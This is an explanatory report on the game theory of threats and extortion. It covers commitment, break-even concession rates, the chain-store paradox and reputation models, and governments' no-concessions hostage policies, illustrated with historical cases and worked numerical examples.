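# Known policies toward threats: how an agent's visible way of responding changes whether it is threatened

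## What makes a threat worth making

A policy toward threats is a rule that sets how likely an agent is to give in to each threat it might receive. Shopkeepers, governments and computer programs can all have one, and outsiders can sometimes learn it before they act, from past conduct, a published law, a good prediction or the program's code. Extortion brings in nothing unless the victim pays, so an agent that everyone expects to refuse may have little to fear from it, though only under certain conditions. Economists have worked on this idea since the 1950s.

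A bank robbery in December 1958 shows the parts of the problem. An elderly woman in New York set a glass of clear liquid on a teller's ledge and passed him a note. According to the note, the glass held acid, two men were with her, and she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with fives, tens and twenties. He handed over $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman retells the story in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, drawing on a lecture that Ellsberg, then a young economist at Harvard, gave in Boston the following March. The woman's glass held tap water, and according to Tim Harford's column *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), she tried again elsewhere and the police caught her.

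The threat worked, though Harford thinks a quick-witted teller might have refused. Throwing acid would have gained the woman nothing but a longer prison sentence, so after a refusal her best option was to pick up the glass and try another bank.

### The game in three moves

In this report, a threat is a conditional announcement that one party (the threatener) will harm another (the target) unless the target complies, where the harm would not otherwise be in the threatener's interest. The target makes a concession if it gives the threatener what was demanded. The condition about interest comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) used "threat" only for acts that the speaker would plainly prefer not to carry out. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he has reason to call them anyway. If he says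 that he will shoot, he is making a threat. The line is less clear when nobody can say what the threatener would have done otherwise, and in those cases a threat can be hard to distinguish from an offer.

The game has three moves. The threatener first chooses whether to make a threat. If it does, the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same sequence and adds the preferences that make it extortion. Concession must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than if it had not been threatened. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than dropping it or never making it.

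Let D be the value of the concession, k the threatener's cost of carrying out a refused threat, c the cost of making the threat at all, and H the harm to the target. With D = 100, k = 20, c = 10 and H = 500, the payoffs are these:

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | 90 | −100 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener drops it | −10 | 0 |
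| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | −30 | −500 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. After a refusal, the threatener loses 30 by carrying out the threat and 10 by walking away, so it walks away. The target foresees this and would refuse, so the threatener, expecting a refusal, never makes the threat. Extortion therefore does not occur between calculating parties who know all the payoffs and cannot change anything about the last move.

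Something therefore has to change the threatener's last move, or the target's view of it. Schelling's answer was commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action it might otherwise not want to take. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) lists four techniques. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was irrational. The text was first given as a lecture on 10 March 1959.

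Suppose the threatener has committed itself, so that a refusal certainly brings the harm. The result depends on when the target's policy becomes visible. If the policy is hidden, the target in effect chooses after the threat has arrived, when it would lose 100 by conceding and 500 by refusing. It concedes, and a threatener who anticipates this gains 90. A private resolve to refuse does not help the target, because the threatener cannot see it and threatens anyway, based on a guess about what targets usually do. The target then loses 400 more than if it had paid.

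If the target's policy is fixed and the threatener sees it in advance, the target has in effect moved first. The threatener would lose 30 by making the threat and get zero by staying away, so it stays away. The target lost 500 by refusing when its policy was hidden, but with the same policy visible it loses nothing, because nobody threatens it.

A threatener does not need full commitment. In Reinhard Selten's 1976 kidnapping model, which *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends, a chance of irrational violence is enough. The kidnapper demands D and the family offers C, between nothing and D. With probability a(1 − C/D), where a is a constant below 1, the kidnapper kills the hostage out of dissatisfaction with the offer, although he gains nothing by it. Otherwise he acts rationally and always prefers to release the hostage and keep the money. Police catch him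 with probability q in either case. The family's best reply is to pay in full any demand up to a/(1 + a) × H/(1 − q), where H is its loss if the hostage dies, and the kidnapper demands exactly that much. If a is one quarter, q one fifth and H 500, he demands 125 and gets it. Better policing raises the demand, because the family is more willing to pay a ransom it is more likely to recover, but it lowers the kidnapper's expected profit overall.

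In Selten's model, the family decides what to offer only after the kidnapper makes his demand. If the family had committed beforehand to offering nothing, and the kidnapper had known this, he would not have taken the hostage. With the same payoffs, he would expect a loss whatever he demanded, because he would get no ransom, would risk prison, and might kill the hostage for no gain.

### The break-even concession rate

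Most targets are neither certain to pay nor certain to refuse. Let p be the probability that the target concedes. A committed threatener gains D with probability p, pays k with probability 1 − p, and pays c whatever happens, so the threat is profitable when

pD − (1 − p)k − c > 0, which rearranges to p > (k + c)/(D + k).

The right-hand side is the break-even concession rate, which in the running example is (20 + 10)/(100 + 20), or 25%. The threatener loses an average of 6 per threat if targets concede one time in five, and gains 10 if they concede one time in three. A visible policy of refusing can therefore deter threats even if the target sometimes concedes, provided the threatener's costs are large enough relative to the prize. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the costs stay the same, the break-even rate falls to about 3%, so a policy firm enough to deter small demands may not deter large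 ones.

A target who can retaliate may raise the cost of carrying out a threat. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000. If making the threat is free, she breaks even when Bob pays one time in three. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, her cost of carrying out the threat rises to $2,500 and her break-even rate to 71%. Pressing his button would also cost Bob $1,000 if deterrence failed.

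Schelling derived the core of the formula by asking how likely a threat can be to fail and still be worth making. He observed that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds. He let P be the probability of failure, and assumed that the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses Y if it fails. If the threatener is sure to carry out a failed threat, the threat is worth making when 1 − P − PY is above zero. This is the break-even condition with c set to zero.

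He also saw that a threatener can lower its break-even rate by committing to carry out a refused threat only with some probability π. Its expected loss when the target refuses then drops from k to πk. If π is 1/2, the break-even rate in the running example falls from 25% to about 18%.

A threatener can lower the chance of punishment only until the target is no longer afraid, and Ellsberg worked out where that point lies. His victim loses nothing if it resists and goes unpunished, 20 if it complies, and 100 if it resists and is punished. Let q now stand for the victim's estimate of the chance of punishment. The victim loses 100q on average by resisting and a certain 20 by complying, so it should comply when q is above one fifth. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In the notation used here it is D/H, which is also one fifth (100/500) in the running example. The chance of punishment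 in Schelling's lottery, π, must exceed the same threshold, and a threatener who sets π just above it needs concessions from only about 13.5% of its targets.

So a victim does not have to be convinced that a threat is real. It only has to think the chance of harm is higher than the ratio of what it is asked to give up to what it stands to lose, and that ratio can be tiny. The teller in New York was giving away the bank's money to protect his own face, so his critical risk was close to zero and a glass of water was enough to make him comply. Casselman cautions that nobody in such a position can measure these quantities precisely, so the calculation helps show how the choice is structured but will rarely give a usable number.

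### When refusal pays the target

Ellsberg's victim faces a single threat that has already been made, but an agent choosing a policy must also consider the future threats it encourages or deters. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000 if others hear of it and make demands of their own. People can see the harm that follows a refusal but not its benefits, which are the threats that nobody made.

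Suppose a target that people expect to concede faces ten threats a year and pays 100 each time, for a total of 1,000. If it switches to a visible policy of refusal, and one threatener a year still comes and carries out the threat, the target loses 500 instead and is 500 better off. If two threats a year still come, it loses 1,000 under either policy. With three, it loses 1,500 by refusing and would do better to pay.

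In general, refusal is worthwhile only when the losses it avoids by preventing threats exceed the extra harm from the threats that still come. For committed threateners, this means that the share of threats surviving the policy must be below D/H, which is Ellsberg's ratio again. The ratio is the same because in both cases the target weighs a sure loss of 100 against a chance of losing 500. For one threat already made, that chance is the likelihood that the threatener means it. For a policy, it is that likelihood multiplied by the fraction of threats that visibility fails to prevent. A target can therefore be right to concede to a threat taken in isolation and right to adopt a rule of refusing every one. But if the harm were 5,000 instead of 500, refusal would have to prevent more than 98% of threats to be worthwhile.

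### Four conditions for deterrence

The outcome then depends on how many threats are still made. A visible policy of refusal prevents threats only if the threatener sees the policy before acting, believes it, takes it into account when deciding whether to threaten, and has nothing to gain except the concession.

A policy can deter a threat only if the threatener learns of it before committing. Schelling (1956) remarked in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it does no good to be "out of town" when the messenger arrives if the sender has already committed to the threat. The defences he collected include time locks on bank vaults and signs on trucks saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign matters as much as the lock, since a lock that robbers do not know about may protect the cargo but still leave the driver exposed to threats. Harford writes that banks later gave their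 tellers similar protection by installing systems that staff could not override.

It is harder to make a threatener believe a policy of refusal than to make the policy visible. When one of the surviving threats arrives, the target in the example can save 400 by paying just this once, and the threatener knows it. Announcing the policy does not remove that temptation. Schelling's remedy was to make the claim true. He imagined a house buyer who signs an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. The seller then has to take the limit seriously. A target could likewise arrange to forfeit more than 400 if it ever concedes. It would then lose less by refusing, even when the harm is certain.

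Without such a device, weak targets will imitate firm ones. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a defender that can burn money to show resolve before a challenger decides whether to attack. The challenger never attacks a defender that is sure to fight. Under one signalling plan in the model, the defender burns money if it has more at stake and burns none if it has less. This plan works only if the defender can commit to it beforehand. Otherwise a defender with less at stake profits by burning the same amount, and the challenger can no longer tell the two apart.

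A threatener may also see the policy, believe it, and threaten anyway. It may not be calculating. Schelling noted that madmen and small children often cannot be controlled by threats, and there is no reason to expect refusals to work better on them. It may send the same demand to everyone without checking who the recipients are. Or it may have committed itself before it learned the target's policy, and if the target has also committed itself, both lose.

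The last condition concerns what the threatener wants. Schelling distinguished burglars who steal for money, whom a large enough penalty deters, from those who steal for fun, whom it does not. A threatener who enjoys the harm is like the second kind of burglar, because a refusal takes away nothing he cares about. A threatener can also profit from how third parties react when he carries out a threat. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes professional kidnappers who kill the hostage every time a family fails to pay, because they want later families to take them seriously. Suppose that in the running example this fear is worth 35 to the threatener. Carrying out a refused threat, which used to cost him 20, now gains him 15. Making the threat cost 10, so he comes out 5 ahead even against a target that never pays. This profit depends on other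 families who might still give in, so no single family can remove it by refusing.

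## A visible record of refusing: the chain-store game

A target that cannot bind itself may still try to show its policy by refusing early threats where later threateners can see. Game theorists have studied this since 1978, when Reinhard Selten, who also created the kidnapping model, published the chain-store game. His analysis implied that a record of refusals should not affect anyone who reasons correctly, but he found that hard to believe.

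### Twenty towns

A chain store has one branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor may open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another. In Trockel's (1986) restatement of the scenario in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, each competitor knows everything that happened in the earlier towns, and all players want only to maximise their own profit. A competitor who stays out earns 1 elsewhere, and the chain store earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain store can share the market peacefully, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

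This can be read as a game about threats, with the chain store (the incumbent) as the target and each competitor as a challenger. Entering the market is a demand, sharing it is a concession, and a price war is a refusal that costs the target money. Economists usually call the price war the threat, which makes the chain store the threatener. The analogy is also imperfect because a shopkeeper who opens a shop to make money is not threatening anyone in Schelling's sense. But the chain store has the same incentives as a target facing a committed threatener.

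Backward induction starts in the twentieth town. The incumbent has no later challengers to deter, and it earns 2 by sharing and nothing by fighting, so it shares. The twentieth challenger foresees this and enters, whatever happened before. In the nineteenth town, the incumbent might like to fight as a warning to the last challenger, but that challenger will enter anyway, so a price war would only lose the incumbent 2. The incumbent shares again, and the nineteenth challenger enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every challenger enters, and the incumbent always shares and earns 40 in total.

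In this argument, challengers learn nothing from the incumbent's past behaviour. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the incumbent had fought every previous challenger, the next one would still expect it not to fight, despite having been certain that the earlier fights would never happen.

Selten compared this with what he called deterrence theory. The incumbent plans, for example, to fight in the first 17 towns and share in the last three. If the first 17 challengers believe it and stay out, it earns 91. If ten of them enter anyway and it fights them, it still earns 41, slightly more than the 40 it gets under backward induction. In Trockel's example, the incumbent fights seven challengers in a row and the next nine stay out. It earns 45 from those nine towns, which is already more than 40 without counting the last four towns.

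Selten wrote that he would follow deterrence theory himself if he had to play the chain store, and that mathematically trained people seemed to accept the induction as valid but reject it as practical advice (quoted in Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023, *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*). He called this conflict the chain-store paradox. He explained it by saying that people decide on several levels, by routine and imagination as well as by reasoning, and that someone can understand a proof without acting on it.

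### A small doubt about the incumbent

Other economists questioned the game's assumptions. Robert Rosenthal argued in 1981 that players should assign probabilities to every later choice in the game instead of treating those choices as certain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, credit him with first pointing out that real challengers cannot be sure of the incumbent's payoffs. An incumbent may have unusually low costs or enjoy being tough. Kreps and Wilson therefore assumed a small probability that the incumbent is a tough type, which prefers fighting to sharing, rather than an ordinary one. The incumbent knows its own type, but the challengers can only infer it from the record.

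They simplified the payoffs to two numbers, a and b, with a above 1 and b between 0 and 1:

| What happens in a town | Challenger | Ordinary incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Challenger enters, incumbent shares | b | 0 | −1 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

A challenger who expects a fight with probability f gains b − f on average by entering, so it enters when f is below b. It breaks even when the probability of a concession is 1 − b.

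The incumbent's reputation, r, is the probability challengers assign to its being the tough type. Let n be the number of challengers left, including the one about to move. Under Kreps and Wilson's rule, the challenger stays out if r is above bⁿ and enters if r is below it.

The rule comes from working backwards again, with the doubt included. With one challenger left, only a tough incumbent fights, so the chance of a fight is r and the challenger enters if r is below b. With two left, an ordinary incumbent also has a reason to fight, because fighting may keep the last challenger out. If r is already above b, it fights for certain, losing 1 now and gaining a in the last town.

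If r is below b, the ordinary incumbent cannot always fight the second-last challenger in an equilibrium (a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own). Both types would then fight, so the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, and the ordinary incumbent would have fought for nothing. Nor can it never fight, because a fight would then prove toughness and the ordinary incumbent would gain by fighting. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to b, where the last challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is r divided by the total chance of a fight, so that chance must be r/b. The second-last challenger enters if r/b is below b, that is, if r is below b². The threshold is multiplied by b again for each earlier challenger.

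Take b = 0.5 and a starting reputation of 1%. Since 0.5⁷ is about 0.8% and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%, a challenger stays out as long as at least seven remain, counting itself. The first 14 of 20 challengers therefore stay out. Each is 99% sure that the incumbent would rather share, but even an ordinary incumbent would fight to deter later challengers. It would fight for certain in the first 13 towns. In the fourteenth, the overall chance of a fight is 64%, which is above the 50% needed to keep a challenger out.

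With six challengers left, that chance drops to 32%, and the fifteenth challenger enters. An ordinary incumbent shares about 69% of the time at this point. Sharing reveals its type, so the remaining five challengers all enter unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises from 1% to about 3%. The next challenger is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a, which is just enough to offset the incumbent's loss from the fight.

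Reputation therefore fails near the end because fewer towns remain to protect. A price war in the second town can deter challengers in 18 later towns, but by the nineteenth only one is left. Challengers know this, so they require stronger evidence of toughness as the end approaches, while an ordinary incumbent has less reason to provide it. The number of towns exposed at the end depends on b and the initial doubt, and does not grow with the length of the game. With 2,000 challengers instead of 20, the incumbent in the example would still be exposed only to the last six. Kreps and Wilson show that the incumbent's average payoff per town approaches a as the game gets longer, however small the initial doubt, but is zero if there is no doubt.

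The rule also shows which challengers are hard to deter. The next table shows how many of the 20 challengers stay out from the start, for three starting reputations and three break-even concession rates.

| Break-even concession rate | Reputation 10% | Reputation 1% | Reputation 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (b = 0.25) | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 50% (b = 0.5) | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 25% (b = 0.75) | 12 | 4 | 0 |

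A one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the incumbent always fights is enough to protect most of the towns when a challenge is risky for the challenger. If the challenger has little to lose compared with the prize, the incumbent would need a longer future or a much better initial reputation to protect any of them.

The threats in the previous section had a break-even rate of 25%, but the table's last row does not quite apply to them. Each time the target refuses, it loses an extra 400 and saves 100 for each later threat this prevents, so it must prevent more than four later threats per refusal to come out ahead. These amounts make a equal to 0.25 in Kreps and Wilson's units. They assumed that a exceeds 1, so that keeping one challenger away makes up for one fight. With a smaller a, they find that early challengers still stay out if enough others are to follow, though play near the end is more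 complicated.

Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the incumbent values a payoff in the next town at δ times the same payoff now. Even if one fight kept out every later challenger, the incumbent would lose 1 today and gain a payoff of a in each later town, so fighting is worthwhile only if δ is above 1/(a + 1). Below that level, Kreps and Wilson's ordinary incumbent gives in to the first challenger, and a challenger stays out only if it already believes the probability that the incumbent is tough is above b.

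### How much doubt is needed, and of what kind

Milgrom and Roberts independently found the same pattern using a different sort of doubt. In their model, any profit-maximising incumbent earns more in a given town by sharing than by fighting. But challengers believe there is a small chance that the incumbent follows a simple rule of always fighting or always sharing, which makes its past conduct informative. Early challengers therefore expect a fight and enter only if the market is lucrative enough to be worth one. The result holds even when the doubt is very small. As the doubt shrinks, the probability that a fight occurs goes to zero, but the probability that the prospect of a fight deters entry need not.

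Kreps and Wilson report an observation of Milgrom's that challengers can fear a fight even when each of them knows the incumbent is ordinary. If each is unsure whether the others know, it fears that the incumbent will fight to impress them. Selten's induction requires the incumbent's weakness to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. That condition is hard to meet outside a textbook. A target that every threatener knows to be weak can therefore still have a reason to refuse, as long as each threatener is unsure what the others know.

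How observers interpret a refusal also matters. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium with two challengers in which the first enters and even a tough incumbent shares the market, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. The formal definition of equilibrium allows this belief, since nobody ever fights in that equilibrium and the second challenger never finds out that it is wrong. Kreps and Wilson rule it out by assuming that fighting never leaves the incumbent with a worse reputation than sharing would. This assumption is reasonable for shopkeepers. But if a target refuses erratically, threateners might reasonably conclude that it is confused or has not understood the demand, and its record would deter them less.

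Trockel disliked relying on doubt about payoffs and tried to keep Selten's fully informed players. He observed that the incumbent's choice matters only if the challenger enters, so the incumbent might as well choose before it knows whether that will happen. The challenger then decides without knowing what the incumbent has planned, and there is a consistent equilibrium in which it stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Repeated price wars could then lead later challengers to expect more of them, without anyone thinking the incumbent irrational. Trockel admits that this reverses the order of events within each town. That is a considerable drawback, because an incumbent that can reconsider its plan after the rival shop opens will want to share the market. His version works best for a target that settles its answer in advance, and in that case the deterrence comes at least partly from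 commitment.

In all these versions the challengers' motives are clear. Kreps and Wilson also considered one incumbent facing the same challenger many times, where the challenger too may be tough and may gain by entering even against certain resistance. Both now have reputations to protect, because a challenger that stays out once shows that it is ordinary, and so does an incumbent that shares once. Each ordinary player prefers to hold out in the hope that the other will give way, and gives in with only a small probability in each round. The result resembles a war of attrition. The incumbent's reputation still has value, but the two may fight for a long time before either benefits, even if both are ordinary and lose money in every round. A visible policy of refusing is thus safer against a succession of one-time threateners than against a single persistent one who also needs to look firm.

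### What a patient target can secure

Kreps and Wilson solved one particular game with a known end. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the single action it would most like to commit to. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, then the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a lower bound. As the player becomes more patient, this bound approaches what the player could have earned by committing openly to the strategy.

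For an endless version of the chain-store game, the reasoning takes only a few steps. Let μ be the initial probability of a type that always fights, and let an ordinary incumbent copy it. A challenger enters only if it puts the chance of a fight at b or less. When a fight follows, Bayes' rule multiplies the incumbent's reputation by at least 1/b. A reputation cannot exceed 100%, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Let k be the largest whole number not above log μ / log b. At most k challengers ever enter, and in the worst case they all come at the start. The incumbent loses 1 in each of those k rounds and gains a in every later one, so its average discounted payoff per round, V, satisfies

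V ≥ −(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏa.

With μ = 1% and b = 0.5, k is 6. If a is 2, the bound is about 0.59 for δ = 0.9, 1.82 for δ = 0.99 and 1.98 for δ = 0.999. The incumbent would earn 2 if it could publicly commit to fighting.

This guarantee is about payoffs, and an incumbent can benefit from it without fighting. Levine and Fudenberg stated the theorem for games in which both sides move at the same time, and they note that it needs modifying when opponents may be unable to tell strategies apart by watching. The chain-store game has this feature, because when a challenger stays out, nobody learns whether the incumbent would have fought. That does not hurt the incumbent, which wants challengers to stay out. But successful deterrence produces no new evidence, so a firm target and a soft one have identical records if nobody has ever threatened either.

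### Noisy records

So far, every challenger has seen exactly what the incumbent did. In practice, outsiders often have to guess from rumours or indirect signs. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) showed that this uncertainty eventually destroys a reputation for behaviour that the player would not choose without a reputation to protect.

The illustration is a game of trust. Each period, a long-lived player either honours a standard or cuts corners, while a short-lived partner decides whether to trust the player. If the partner trusts, the player earns 2 by honouring the standard and 3 by cutting corners. If the partner does not trust, the player earns 0 and 1 respectively. The partner is better off trusting only if the player is likely enough to honour the standard. Everyone sees only a signal of the player's action, which is good with probability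 p if the player honours the standard and with a lower probability q if it cuts corners.

If partners are certain that the player is ordinary, then for a wide range of signals the highest average payoff it can get is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), however patient it is. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, that is about 1.83. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that if there is a small chance that the player always honours the standard, a sufficiently patient player can expect, at the start, to average almost 2, so the noise seems to do little damage so far.

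The damage comes later, once the player has built a strong reputation. One bad signal then hardly changes what partners believe, because even an honest player produces bad signals occasionally, so the player loses little by cutting corners once. But if it does so regularly, its signals gradually become worse than an honest player's would be, and partners who keep count will notice. If it never cut corners, partners would expect honest behaviour from both types and stop learning from the signals, which would remove its reason to behave honestly. Cripps and colleagues prove that partners almost surely discover an ordinary player's type in the end. With perfect observation this need not happen, because a single lapse would reveal the player's type immediately, which gives it good reason to avoid one.

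The theorem is compatible with the 1992 guarantee. The theorem describes the distant future for a given level of patience, while the guarantee covers the average payoff expected at the start. A patient player can earn nearly the full value of its reputation over many years before losing it.

The danger for a target that refuses threats is a concession that might look like something else. If the next threatener hears of a payment only as a rumour, a target with a long record of refusals can pay once and lose little, so it will be tempted to pay again. The theorem does not carry over completely, because it assumes that partners could work out the player's behaviour from the signals whatever they themselves did. A challenger who stays out generates no signal about whether the incumbent would have fought, so a reputation wears away in this way only when threats still arrive and the target responds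 to them.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a source of new uncertainty, for instance if the long-lived player's type can change over time. A new owner or minister might bring such a change. Outsiders would then have to keep checking whether the current decision-maker is tough, and an ordinary one could again gain by acting tough. The same change could also make a target lose its reputation for firmness, because the new minister has not refused anyone yet. A follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), studies private reputations, where the player cannot tell exactly what its opponent believes.

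### Partial records

A record may be accurate but incomplete. Suppose an incumbent has m later challengers who would all stay out as long as they have heard of no concession, and each hears of a given concession with probability s. Sharing now saves the incumbent 1, but it expects to lose a in each of about sm later towns, so it should fight if sma is above 1. If a is 2 and ten challengers remain, fighting is worthwhile even if each has only a 6% chance of hearing of a concession. If one challenger remains, that chance must be above 50%. An incomplete record can therefore support refusal for most of a long series, but near the end it stops doing so sooner than a complete record would.

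The penalty for conceding is also limited if threateners see only the last few responses, because a concession then does harm only until it drops out of view. In the example with losses of 100 and 500, refusing is better only if a concession would remain visible to more than four threateners who would otherwise have stayed away. With fewer than four, the target does better to concede and wait for its record to clear.

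Gaps in the record cause the most trouble when they leave out concessions in particular. Both parties to a ransom payment, for example, often prefer to keep it quiet. A threatener who sees ten refusals and no payments therefore has to estimate what share of payments it would have heard about. If that share is very small, the threatener can infer little from the record about how often the target pays, and a target that never pays has a weaker reputation for refusing than it deserves. Such a target would gain by opening its accounts to outsiders, if it could do so convincingly.

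### Evidence from firms, laboratories and separatist conflicts

Milgrom and Roberts mention several markets in which firms may have fought for the sake of their reputations. Government studies in Britain and the United States early in the twentieth century found that established shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut new entrants. When Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, Maxwell House responded with fierce price wars, which may have helped keep Folger's out of New York City. It is hard to establish whether a firm cut its prices with later rivals in mind, as Milgrom and Roberts concede, since a price war may also be ordinary competition.

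Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had subjects play the chain-store game for money, with some incumbents assigned payoffs that made fighting profitable. Experienced subjects in the role of the ordinary incumbent fought early challengers, as the 1982 models imply and Selten's induction does not. This supports the general pattern more than the exact mechanism, because a subject who fights early may be calculating how later challengers will revise their estimate of the chance of a fight, or may have found by trial and error that fighting keeps people away. Some people also dislike giving in, and challengers who suspect this have reason to doubt that an incumbent will give in, whatever payoffs the experimenter announces.

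The political scientist Barbara Walter applied the idea to governments facing demands for autonomy or independence. A government with several ethnic minorities resembles the incumbent because if it grants one group's demand, others may come forward. In work published in 2006, she found that governments were less likely to accommodate a separatist movement when the country contained more groups that might make similar demands later. She also found that groups were more likely to seek self-determination from a government that had already given way to another group. The second finding matters more for deterrence because it concerns what challengers do, while the first shows only that governments act as if their record mattered.

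Other researchers have questioned that link. Erika Forsberg's 2013 study of territorial concessions did not find the domino effect that governments fear, in which concessions to one group lead others to take up separatist conflict. Countries with many minorities also differ from countries with few in ways, such as poverty or weak institutions, that could affect both how often groups rebel and how governments respond. And governments choose where to concede. If they concede mainly where no other group is likely to follow, concessions will look safer in the data than they would be elsewhere, which could hide a real deterrent effect of refusal.

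## Governments that say they will not pay for hostages

Governments also build a record in their dealings with kidnappers. The United States and Britain follow a no-concessions policy, a publicly announced rule never to give threateners what they demand. The American version, quoted in *"No Concessions" With No Teeth* (Clendenin, 2007), rules out paying ransom, releasing prisoners or changing policy for anyone holding an American citizen. President Reagan gave the usual reason in 1985 when he said, according to War on the Rocks, that America would never make concessions to terrorists because doing so would only invite more terrorism.

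Many observers think other Western governments pay despite denying it. Asharq Al-Awsat names Germany and France among those that have paid without acknowledging it, and according to Boston University's *POV*, France and Spain have implicitly admitted that they at least helped. If kidnappers keep track of these differences and refusal deters them, they should prefer French or Spanish captives to American ones.

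### How the American policy came about

The U.S. no-concessions policy did not start as a plan for deterrence, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), which draws on hostage research that Jenkins began at the RAND Corporation in 1972. When urban guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador in September 1969, Washington held that the host government should do whatever was necessary to free him, and Brazil released 15 prisoners. The guerrillas kidnapped the German ambassador the following June and the Swiss ambassador that December, obtaining the release of 40 and 70 prisoners. Washington tacitly approved similar releases elsewhere in Latin America. Its main concern was that host governments might leave it to negotiate with the kidnappers itself.

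In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about the demand, he said the government would not give in to blackmail: "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The kidnappers heard this on a broadcast, and hours later they killed two American diplomats and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general policy, but it came too late to deter these kidnappers.

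The policy binds only the American government. Families and employers may negotiate and pay, and in 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who did. The United States has also let other governments make concessions for American hostages. Clendenin argues that private ransom insurance undermines the official position, since a kidnapper who wants cash has no reason to care who pays. Britain has gone further by forbidding insurers, in its Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, to reimburse a ransom paid to terrorists.

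### What a pledge needs in order to work

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003) summarise their model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, and more spending makes an attempt to take hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of capturing someone and of getting what they want afterwards, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attempt, a capture followed by a concession, or a capture followed by a refusal.

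Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and p the chance that the government then concedes. Let W be the terrorists' gain from a concession, N their gain from holding a hostage whose government refuses, and L their loss if the attempt fails. They attack when

s[pW + (1 − p)N] − (1 − s)L > 0.

This extends the earlier break-even condition to allow for failed attempts and for terrorists who profit even from a refusal. Suppose W is 100, N is 20 and L is 40. If half of all attempts succeed, the terrorists attack only if they think the chance of a concession, p, is above 25%. If they fully believe a pledge to refuse, p is zero and they expect to lose 10, so they stay away. If four attempts in five succeed, they expect to gain 8 even when they are certain that the government will refuse.

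Sandler and Arce list four assumptions behind the claim that a pledge ends hostage taking. Terrorists must believe the pledge, and they must gain only from concessions, so N cannot be positive. These two assumptions match conditions from the first section. The government must also spend enough on protection to prevent successful captures, and everyone must have all the relevant information, in particular about how much a refusal will harm the government.

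The last assumption causes the most trouble, because a government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. The target from the first section, which loses 100 by conceding and 500 by refusing, will keep its pledge if breaking it loses it a further 450. But if the next group of hostages is worth 2,000 to it, it does better to pay and accept the damage to its reputation. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government no longer wants to follow it when the time comes to act. Sandler and Arce give the example of Maalot in May 1974, when Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for captured schoolchildren despite its own pledge not to negotiate.

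Kidnappers can exploit this by choosing their victims. If one potential hostage in twenty is valuable enough to make the government give in, kidnappers who seize people at random face a 5% chance of a concession, which is too low to make kidnapping worthwhile in the example where half of attempts succeed. If they can identify and reach the valuable people, the chance is close to 100%. A government that would keep its word for 19 out of 20 potential hostages can therefore still attract the kidnappers it most wants to deter. Lapan and Sandler propose limiting the government's discretion, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding.

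The Reagan administration broke its pledge not to pay for hostages within months. In 1985 and 1986 it secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence over groups holding Americans in Lebanon. The groups released several hostages, but Jenkins notes that kidnappers seized others during the same period, so they still had people to trade. After press reports exposed the deal in late 1986, anyone could see that Washington had traded arms for valuable hostages.

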